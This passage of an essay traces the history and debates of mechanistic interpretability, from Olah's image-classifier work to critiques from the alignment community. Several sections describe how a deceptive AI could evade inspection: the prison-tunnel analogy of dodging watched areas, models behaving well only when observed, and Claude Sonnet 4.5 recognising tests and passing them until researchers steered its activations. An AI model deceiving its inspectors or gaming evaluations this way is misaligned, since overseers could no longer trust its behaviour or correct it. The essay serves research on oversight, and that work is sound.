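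Schut and colleagues called the result a proof of concept, since only four people took part. They acknowledged that the grandmasters might have improved by learning to look for stranger moves in general, though they thought such experienced players were less likely to be influenced this way. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions would have helped settle this. The researchers did run that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

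The grandmasters also did not study the network's internals. The researchers used those to choose which positions to show, but the lessons consisted of AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. Nobody gave the players a name or a rule for any concept. The researchers tried to describe one of the concepts afterwards and admitted that it was not clear exactly what its examples had in common. In 2017, Carter and Nielsen had wanted models to present their principles explicitly, but AlphaZero's remained implicit, like the font tool's rule about the hole in the A.

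This is moderate evidence for the scientific half of the microscope idea. Looking inside a network helped researchers find material that world champions seem to have learned from. But chess is an unusually easy subject because a strong program can check every answer, while a scientist who extracted a hypothesis about a disease would have to test it in the laboratory. Experts may also disagree about what they see in a network, as the pathologists who read activation atlases did.

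A model's most valuable knowledge may be the hardest for people to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards representations alien to people. This fits Olah's expectation that the concepts of very strong systems would become harder to learn, though a deep layer might also drop a human concept because the concept is no longer necessary for choosing a move.

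The AlphaZero study provides almost no evidence for the safety claim. It does suggest that researchers can use an agent trained by reinforcement learning as a microscope. But AlphaZero searches for winning moves, so it would fail the check for optimization that Hubinger proposed in 2020. This did not matter in the experiment, because a chess program poses little danger whether people read its internals or let it play. To test the safety claim, researchers would need a predictor powerful enough to be dangerous as an agent, and a reliable way to tell that it had not become an agent.

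## Doubts in the alignment community about visualizing image classifiers

Almost all the evidence for Olah's four routes to safer AGI came from image classifiers, which cannot plan, hold a conversation or deliberately deceive anyone. Hubinger had published his account of the routes on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on aligning very capable AI. Many of its readers worried about systems that could do all three.

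Ben Pace, who helped run the site, moved *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to the top of the front page. Daniel Filan later nominated the post for a review of the best posts of 2019, because he thought AI safety researchers on the site underrated its way of thinking about interpretability. But in his own review, in the comments, Filan concluded that the public evidence could not convince readers that the research was promising, and that they would have to defer to the researchers who were optimistic about it.

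Rohin Shah already agreed with much of Olah's view. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said he expected AI systems to become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful, because they would learn more of the features that people use. He later wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that this was very similar to Olah's picture, and that he had not known Olah's views at the time. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than if Olah had persuaded him, but the two views were not fully independent, because Shah knew Olah's published work on image classifiers. Shah also called his view an intuition that he could not yet argue for.

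### Whether the methods would work on other models

Olah told Pace that people usually granted he was making progress on vision models but said his approach would fail on models with some other property. That property might be language, planning, reinforcement learning, very large size, or a lack of visual features to look at. Olah thought this concern was reasonable, more so for some properties than others, and he could imagine the work stalling.

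He replied that he thought nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and that many people had considered it impossible to really understand them. If critics raised their standard after each success, he argued, they would misjudge how hard the problem was. This is a good reason to distrust confident pessimism, but it does not show that the next kind of network will be as easy to understand as InceptionV1.

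Olah and Dario Amodei soon left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where they tested whether their approach to image classifiers would carry over to language models. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), they quickly found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing a pattern, and a few neurons with a clear meaning. But the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Superposition, which the group had suspected in InceptionV1, was much worse in language models and held up progress until researchers began to use sparse autoencoders.

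With autoencoders, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so these were probably at most 3% of the total. The company also traced some chains of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin", much as windows and wheels activate the car detector in InceptionV1. The general idea of features connected in circuits therefore worked on language models, but reading neurons one at a time mostly did not, although Cammarata and others now argue that researchers gave up on it too early.

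Planning and agency are still difficult to interpret. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach in December 2025. Models now write long outputs, interact over many turns and use tools, so a researcher has much more to explain than one pass through a network. Also, when a researcher disables one component, others may compensate for it (self-repair), which makes the experiment's result ambiguous. The team's list of obstacles included several properties Olah had listed in 2019.

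### Transparency and security

Pace raised a different objection in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), a response to Shah's argument for building AI by understanding its parts. Pace thought this approach was enough for bridges, but that AI was unusual because a badly designed AI, unlike a bridge, might search for its own weak points, hide them from the engineers, and wait until it could make the whole system fail at once.

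He compared the problem to a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. The staff start watching office block 17, rewarding good work there and punishing bad work. The work improves, but prisoners who had planned to dig a tunnel in block 17 dig it in block 18 instead.

Suppose the prison has 20 blocks and the staff can watch 15 of them. If the prisoners dig their tunnel in a random block, the staff will see it 75% of the time. If the prisoners know which blocks the staff watch, they can dig in another one, and the staff will never see the tunnel. This is true even if the staff watch 19 blocks, so the prison is not secure until they can watch all 20.

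Developers can already read every weight in a neural network, so in one sense it is completely transparent. Pace worried that people understand it only at some levels of description, and that harmful computation could move to a level they do not understand. He also doubted that translating a network into readable code would be enough, because it is very hard to secure a large program that nobody designed to be secure.

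The prison analogy applies only if a network can respond to inspection, as prisoners can move a tunnel when they see the guards. InceptionV1 did not change when Olah's group looked at its neurons. A network could adapt if developers trained it on what their tools showed, a risk described in the 2018 article, or if it was capable enough to know about the tools and work around them. Pace was thinking of the second case. He thought the Distill work seemed mostly very helpful, but he could not tell how the Clarity team expected dangerous optimization to enter a system, or why people would then be able to find and remove it.

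One commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* replied that developers should try never to create a powerful adversary. A detector that looks for dangerous optimization early in training does not have to outwit anything, but it has to be very reliable, because a single accidental failure could produce an adversary that is hard to correct. The commenter assumed that AI would improve gradually, and expected to be much less optimistic if it improved in a sudden jump.

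### Models that deceive their inspectors

According to Hubinger's post, developers would get a second chance only if the AI was not trying to deceive their tools. Many people in the field thought this left out the main danger. Shah told AI Impacts that if a misaligned AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, since otherwise they would notice and turn it off. He believed most people who thought about the risk agreed.

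Shah was still optimistic, because he expected to see milder deception well before anything catastrophic. He also expected feature visualization, or something like it, to help. After describing how Olah used it, he imagined that applying it to a neuron in a future system might show that the neuron detects whether one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other. So by August 2019, at least one AI safety researcher outside the group was describing the technique as a possible way to understand dangerous AI.

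*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) explained why finding a neuron whose feature visualization looks like a gun would not show that a network is dangerous: the network might just be good at recognizing guns. Similarly, a model may know about lies without being able to lie well, or be able to lie without doing so.

A deceptive model's reasoning might also contain no plan to deceive at the time of an inspection. The model might behave well simply because that is a good strategy when somebody is watching, so an inspector could read all of its reasoning and find nothing wrong. Charbel-Raphaël quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which does not need a plan for what to do in a jungle. Hubinger had also ranked interpretability tools on eight levels, of which only levels seven and eight would help against deception, and Charbel-Raphaël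 put the field at level two.

*Transparency and AGI safety*, a post that supported the Clarity team's programme, had already suggested one way around this. Since networks learn gradually, developers could watch a model during training and discard it before it fully acquired a dangerous ability, for example if a model meant to run a paperclip factory was learning about biological weapons. They would have to read the network's knowledge exactly from its weights, which the post acknowledged nobody was close to doing.

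Critics of interpretability also have to explain what would work better. Amodei compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something but are clearly unreliable. Amodei hoped internal evidence would catch models "red-handed" and help settle a debate that had become polarized because real-world evidence was so scarce.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda did not expect current research to produce a highly reliable way to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. A commenter on the piece doubted Amodei's other hope. The commenter was sceptical that researchers who found a deceptive model by studying its internals could convince anyone else without also showing the model behaving badly.

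The best practical test so far comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. It had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction $v$ in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted some of it:

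$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the adjusted activations $h'$, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This is close to the case Hubinger had excluded. The model behaved well because it recognized the test, and the researchers learned more by changing its internals. But they did not uncover a long-term plan, and they only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It is also hard to tell whether such a change reveals hidden behaviour or causes new behaviour, as the false confessions in the AuditBench experiments showed.

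Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and decided that "out of reach" had been a little too strong. He still thought looking for deception was much simpler without interpretability, and noted that the first major findings about deception in language models had come from studying their behaviour.

### Whether understanding would speed up AI

Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up progress in AI, but bet that its benefits would outweigh this. According to Hubinger, Olah reasoned that if people could design better models by understanding them than by automated trial and error, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also understand what they were building. Otherwise, interpretability would lose one of its benefits, but it would not speed up progress, and developers could still use it for auditing.

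Ray Arnold, who posts as Raemon, pointed out a third possibility. Opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs might be good enough to produce it but not to make it safe, in which case some understanding would be worse than none. Arnold had come to see more value in persuading AI researchers to understand what they were building, but he distrusted the argument for the bet because it seemed too clever.

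Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so opaque methods could probably do it too. He pictured many possible paths to AGI, some shorter and some safer, and thought transparency research might open one that was both. Developers who then took the fastest path without thinking about safety would still be on a safer one than before.

Shah thought Arnold's argument was the overly clever one. He argued that understanding AI better directly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want. Arnold's worry applied only if there was a dangerous middle range of understanding and the field was still below it, and Shah gave less weight to arguments that needed more steps like these. He added that if Arnold was right, researchers would have to pass through the dangerous range to reach safety, so they should either race through it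 or work in secret until they knew how to build safe systems. He thought these conclusions showed that something was wrong with the argument.

Some people later accepted a conclusion that Shah had found odd in 2019. Charbel-Raphaël quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities.

Steven Byrnes distinguished understanding a trained network from understanding why a design works. He thought the first was very good for safety, while the second mainly increased capabilities. He expected researchers to work out the second anyway, because those who understood their designs would outcompete those who relied on automated search, but he thought the first might not happen unless people like Olah made it a priority. On this view, studying InceptionV1's neurons was one of the safer ways to learn about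 AI. Olah replied that one kind of understanding might lead to the other, which makes the distinction less reassuring, but he also said he would be more cautious if interpretability were already accelerating progress.

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël argued that interpretability research was contributing to AI capabilities. He wrote that research on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, had led to better model designs. He added that a method much like the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer partway through its layers, had been used to make models run faster rather than to detect deception.

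In his later review, he judged that he had probably been wrong about the danger. Interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities, and it seemed easier to use for removing an ability from a model than for adding one. He would not be very surprised if it eventually led to a much more efficient way of training AI. But the evidence so far favours Olah's position, partly because interpretability has been less useful for designing models than he had hoped.

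### Whether the problem was solvable

Pace noticed that people had very different ways of deciding whether to continue with a research problem. Olah had made progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop. Pace contrasted him with Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who, as Pace understood it, had tried to make machine learning systems understandable but made little progress.

Taylor's post, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), is about a different subject, an agenda of eight theoretical problems in aligning advanced machine learning systems, such as how to give a system goals about the real world. She had chosen the problems because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but they turned out to be very difficult, and it was often unclear what would count as a solution. Although she officially led the project, she spent most of her time on other work.

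Her experience is weak evidence against Olah's project, because nobody in her account tried and failed to read a trained network. The lesson she drew supports Olah's choice of problem. She had come to think that a strong intuition that a problem was solvable was a better guide than a merely plausible argument, and Olah had such an intuition.

Olah's start had also been slow. He told Pace that he hit many dead ends in roughly his first three years, including visualizing very small networks and focusing on dimensionality reduction, the method behind his 2015 maps. DeepDream excited him, but he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool. Pace quoted Paul Christiano's similar observation that researchers often fail when they first try a problem, then solve it after ten years of effort.

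Filan was not sure that Olah had made as much progress as it seemed. He thought the bizarre images that feature visualization produces without constraints suggested that researchers did not really understand what the neurons represented.

In the comments on the 2023 critique, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that a successful explanation should capture 90% of what training put into a part of a model. By this standard, a system built from the explanation would perform as well as one trained with 90% of the computing power. The explanation should succeed on parts chosen at random, not just those that are easiest to explain. He estimated that fully explaining a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

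Greenblatt thought existing work was very far from meeting his standard. The explanation of curve detectors accounted for about half of the loss, which measures a network's error. He thought this was probably well under 10% by his standard, since the last improvements in loss take most of the training. The standard applies to attempts to understand a whole model from its smallest parts, and he saw a clearer case for methods that look for something specific at a higher level.

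### What else researchers could be doing

By 2023, the critics worried more that interpretability was taking people away from better work than that it would fail. Charbel-Raphaël, who taught courses on AI safety, found that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of one training programme were about interpretability. He recalled showing people a feature visualization and being asked what the point was. He thought the best argument for the field was that it attracted students.

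He drew on a series of posts by Stephen Casper, whose team later tested nine tools on hidden trojans. Casper observed that engineers hardly ever used interpretability tools in real products. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, blocked forbidden pictures just by measuring how similar each one was to a list of banned concepts. Casper also criticized the field for studying toy problems, choosing favourable examples and relying too much on human effort. He wanted people to judge interpretability by the same standard as other methods.

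Richard Ngo strongly disagreed that researchers should have to justify their work by its foreseeable uses. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before people knew what it was, and he considered interpretability the best hope of understanding deep learning in a principled way. But he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen to work on interpretability. Abram Demski thought researchers could do better, and that much of the critique showed only that existing work was unimpressive. Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, said he valued interpretability mainly for the new tools it might provide, such as a way for one AI to criticize another's internal reasoning in a debate. He wanted to test interpretability on practical tasks because people who had misunderstood a model would fail at them.

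In 2025, Amodei defended interpretability mainly by arguing that time was short. He expected it to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted companies and universities to put more people on the problem, and governments to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies would have enough of a lead to use part of it for interpretability work. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

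Neel Nanda had once hoped to understand models completely, but Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, said Nanda now thought this hope was probably dead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he urged people to stop treating interpretability as the one true path to detecting deception and to combine it with other imperfect methods, such as situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

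How much it helps to combine checks depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss 30% of deceptive models will together miss 2.7% if their failures are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same models. Interpretability could therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as it catches some deceptive models that pass them.

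The pragmatic approach that Nanda's team adopted in 2025 also means trying the simplest methods first. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by practical results makes researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that skip that work. Whatever scores well then survives, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 shows why people disagree about this. A direction obtained from a single pair of prompts made the audit much more informative, but the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was still very incomplete.

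## Safety research or basic science: what the participants later said

Whether the early work was safety research, or basic science that acquired a safety reason afterwards, depends on whether one judges it by the researchers' private motives, the reasons they published at the time, who funded them and why, or any later use of the results to make AI safer. These criteria can give different answers. For example, a chemist might study a poison out of curiosity, on an army grant, publish the results as biology, and later see doctors turn the poison into a medicine.

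### What Olah remembered

By his own account, Olah did not take up neural networks because he was worried about AI. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked instead of attending university, and he spent about a year on 3D printers. He then joined a seminar on neural networks in Toronto, which Michael Nielsen was giving as practice for writing a textbook on the subject. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he couldn't get over the fact that networks did things nobody knew how to program, and that nobody knew what was going on inside them. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had been sceptical about the printers when the two had dinner, but had not suggested machine learning.

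In the same interview, Olah said he cared about the question for safety reasons, but also because it was such a crazy fact about the world. He was describing his interest as of 2021. When he described how it began, he did not mention safety.

Olah's best-known remark on the subject dates from 2019, when he wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". Ben Pace had been wondering how researchers decide whether to persist with a hard problem, and Olah had just described his years of false starts. He had spent almost seven years on the question and found the partial answers beautiful. He was comparing that beauty with his optimism that the problem could be solved, so the remark explains why he kept going but doesn't show how much he cared about safety.

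He came closer to comparing the two motives in 2021, when he described research as a market in which people invest in ideas. He said a researcher can beat this market by caring about something that others neglect, such as safety, or by having an insight that few people share. He described much of his own work as a bet on the insight that people could understand neural networks if they put in enough effort.

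In the other 2021 episode, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the host suggested that Olah had spent eight years helping to solve the alignment problem. Olah did not dispute this, but said he had no very confident view of safety and had often been wrong about it. He preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe. His answer suggests that he probably had not started from a particular danger and looked for a tool against it.

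He said that, apart from safety and curiosity, he was partly motivated by the hope of a future that people could understand. He imagined one in which AI was safe but people had become irrelevant, living happily in a world they did not understand, and he found this sad. In his January 2015 essay, he had expressed a similar worry, that people would leave whole kinds of data to computers. This motive therefore has support in a text from 2015, which his later statements about safety lack.

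In February 2023, Olah published a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), that set out a very ambitious safety goal, which was to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. His best guess was that researchers would have to show that the model contained no features that could take part in deliberately doing that thing. He called this goal a "North Star" and said nobody was close to reaching it. He ended by saying he believed that networks are full of beautiful structure. He called this belief perhaps only "semi-rational", but said he found it the most emotionally motivating. Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), he gave contributing to safety and revealing beautiful structure as the research's two end goals.

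Olah gave the same two reasons to a general audience in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that what happens inside neural networks is a really exciting scientific question, and added that it is also a deep question for safety. He compared people who find neural networks dull because the training rules are simple to someone complaining that evolution is boring.

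### How far to trust these memories

Small details in the interviews are unreliable. In 2021 Olah recalled that the network had drawn arms attached to a barbell, but the 2015 post had dumbbells. He thought he had spent five or six years at Google Brain, though the introduction to the same interview gave four. Remembered motives are harder to check than details like these, and people may unconsciously make their old reasons resemble their current ones.

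In this case, that bias should have made safety more prominent, because by 2021 Olah had helped start a company focused on AI safety and was speaking to an audience that cared about AI risk. He still volunteered that he was curious. Mordvintsev and colleagues expressed a similar curiosity when they introduced the first pictures in June 2015, saying that people "actually understand surprisingly little" about why some models work and others don't. The evidence for early curiosity is therefore good, and stronger than the evidence for an early safety motive. Olah did recall trying to talk to colleagues at Google Brain about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and thought they were "just confused" by him. But he did not say whether those conversations were about AI, and many effective altruists worked on poverty or animal welfare.

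### What his co-authors wanted

Mordvintsev started DeepDream. Olah remembered hearing him give a talk about the early results and dropping every other project to join in. Mordvintsev told the writer Arthur I. Miller that the idea came to him in Zurich just after midnight on 18 May 2015, when he got up to check a noise and found himself "surrounded by dozens of very beautiful ideas". One of the first images, *Father Cat*, is dated 26 May. Mordvintsev later found these images again and let Artnome (2018) publish them.

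In an interview in Kate Vass Galerie's *CHAPTER III — ORGANISM*, Alexander Mordvintsev described DeepDream as part of his efforts to understand deep networks and differentiable programming, which means writing programs that a computer can improve by following gradients. He said his more recent work on artificial life felt like a return to his roots, because he had grown up with books about cellular automata, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns on a grid. The gallery's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev* also presents DeepDream as research, one experiment in several years of trying to work out what happens inside networks, even though a gallery has a reason to emphasize the art.

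The best evidence of Carter's and Schubert's motives is what they signed. Carter signed Google's 2019 post about activation atlases, which did not mention safety, and had written with Nielsen about using AI to extend human thought. Schubert signed OpenAI's post about the same atlases, which gave auditing as a main reason for the work. These posts show what the two were willing to publish, which may be less than they believed or may reflect what their employers preferred. Olah warned in 2019 that others in the circle around Distill might not share his views on safety.

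Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, has written more about the group's evidence than about its motives. In 2019 the two of them found the circuit in which InceptionV1 seems to hide information about cars among its dog detectors. Cammarata wrote in 2026 that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that nothing later in the network recovers the hidden car information. He now thinks they mistook ordinary generalization for something stranger. His account of the finding changed over seven years even though the network was still available to check, and nobody can re-examine a motive in this way.

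### Scholars on how the community formed

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) wrote a history of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, from the point of view of people who already studied language models. They argue that the field started with technical aims in computer vision and later attracted people worried about AI risk.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" supports this order of events. Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits articles, which began in March 2020. He has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability at the time but were losing researchers' trust. That distinction was about method, and people with no interest in AI risk could have drawn it too.

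The newcomers arrived after the group turned to language models in 2021. Many came from outside machine learning because they believed that language models threatened human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI. When Olah left Google, by contrast, he wanted to share interpretability research while it was still in progress because he saw no downside to doing so.

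The newcomers often repeated work that language researchers had done years before. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes the resulting clash, in which established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods, and the newcomers replied that their own detailed explanations gave deeper insight. By then the word "mechanistic" often indicated who had done the research more than how it was done.

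Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define the field partly by its "strong motivation towards AI safety". They were describing the field in 2024, so their definition is compatible with safety having become a motivation later in its history. A reader who knows only the later community could easily assume that the people who made the images in 2015 had the same reasons.

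Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is less useful for the Distill group's work before 2020. They follow language researchers back to 2013 but begin their account of the mechanistic community with the Circuits articles. They do not examine Olah's 2016 work on AI accidents or the 2018 conversations about safety that his group acknowledged in print. They also rely partly on Olah's later explanation of the name, so their history is not fully independent of his memory.

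### Who paid

The Thiel Fellowship paid for Olah's first year or so of machine learning, but it had no stake in the subject. He then worked at Google, first as an intern for two years. Jeff Dean had offered him the internship after hearing him speak, when Google Brain had about 30 people. Olah did some work on other projects, but said he mainly tried to figure out what was going on inside networks. In its announcements, Google justified this research as scientifically interesting and useful to other researchers.

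When Olah wanted to build a team around his own approach, he, his manager and Dean agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it, though he said both had been very supportive. He moved to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team. In the interview, he said he moved because he had an unusual vision for the research and wanted to work in public, and he did not mention safety. OpenAI, one of the two companies that paid for the work, did call it relevant to safety in 2019.

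Money intended to reduce AI risk played only a peripheral role in the early work, through Open Philanthropy's contribution to the Distill prize. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism have since given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

### Whether anyone used it for safety

In 2021 Olah said that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He had therefore thought about how partial success could help. If researchers could not understand a whole model, they might still understand its social reasoning well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone. If that failed, they might catch some problems before release, or at least learn how common problems were becoming as models grew more powerful.

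By 2023 he was giving the pictures a modest role, comparing a feature visualization to a variable name in a computer program. "4c:447" means nothing to most people, while a picture of a car suggests what the neuron does. The picture is some evidence, but the weights contain the actual instructions, and a researcher who wants to be confident has to investigate further.

Anthropic and other companies now use directions in a model's activations to audit and monitor it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace much of this toolkit to researchers outside the Distill group, which makes it harder to credit the safety benefit to Distill's work. Language researchers were doing arithmetic with word vectors by 2013 and training probes on hidden layers by 2016. The Distill group helped persuade people that looking inside networks was worthwhile, but that influence is harder to measure than the use of a particular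 tool.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning away from reverse-engineering whole models. This implies that the team saw the earlier kind of research as contributing to safety indirectly at most.

### Three readings of the same record

Olah's friendships and career suggest that safety may have been a motivation all along. He knew Amodei by 2013, wrote about AI accidents with him in 2016, and later went on to Anthropic. The early articles do not mention safety, but this is weak evidence about his private motives, because he may have left out his ethical concerns knowing that they confused his colleagues at Google.

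The group's choice of what to study is some evidence that it was doing basic science. Olah thought that agents trained with rewards could cause a much wider range of accidents than other models, yet his group spent years on an image classifier whose neurons happened to be easy to interpret. That choice fits people who wanted to know how networks work. But machine learning at the time mostly meant computer vision, so a researcher worried about safety might have started with the same network.

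In a forum discussion of *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that followed this work, one reader suggested how the research could be both safety research and basic science. The reader described it as a scientific question that did not directly address dangerous goals inside a model, but that would matter for safety if people had to understand networks before they could build practical safeguards. On this view, someone could do basic science because of a safety concern, and their daily work would look the same as if they were only curious.

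The record fits a mix of curiosity and concern for safety that changed over time. Curiosity explains why Olah took up the question and kept at it through the failures. Safety better explains some later choices, such as the 2018 proposal to train models on how they reach decisions and the game of finding planted flaws. The published texts roughly match this account. Safety appears gradually in them, and more in Olah's than in his colleagues', with one line in 2016, a developed proposal in 2018, and a prominent argument in 2019 that OpenAI published and Google did not.

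The reasons given in print are the easiest to establish, because the texts survive. It is also clear who paid for the work, but much less clear what Google's managers hoped to gain from it. Researchers can establish whether a particular tool has helped in an audit, but they will probably continue to disagree about how much credit the early pictures deserve. There is fairly good evidence that Olah was curious from the beginning and cared about AI accidents by 2016, but it does not show how much each motive influenced a given project. There is much less evidence about his co-authors' motives. Emails and project proposals from 2014 to 2017 would help more than another interview.
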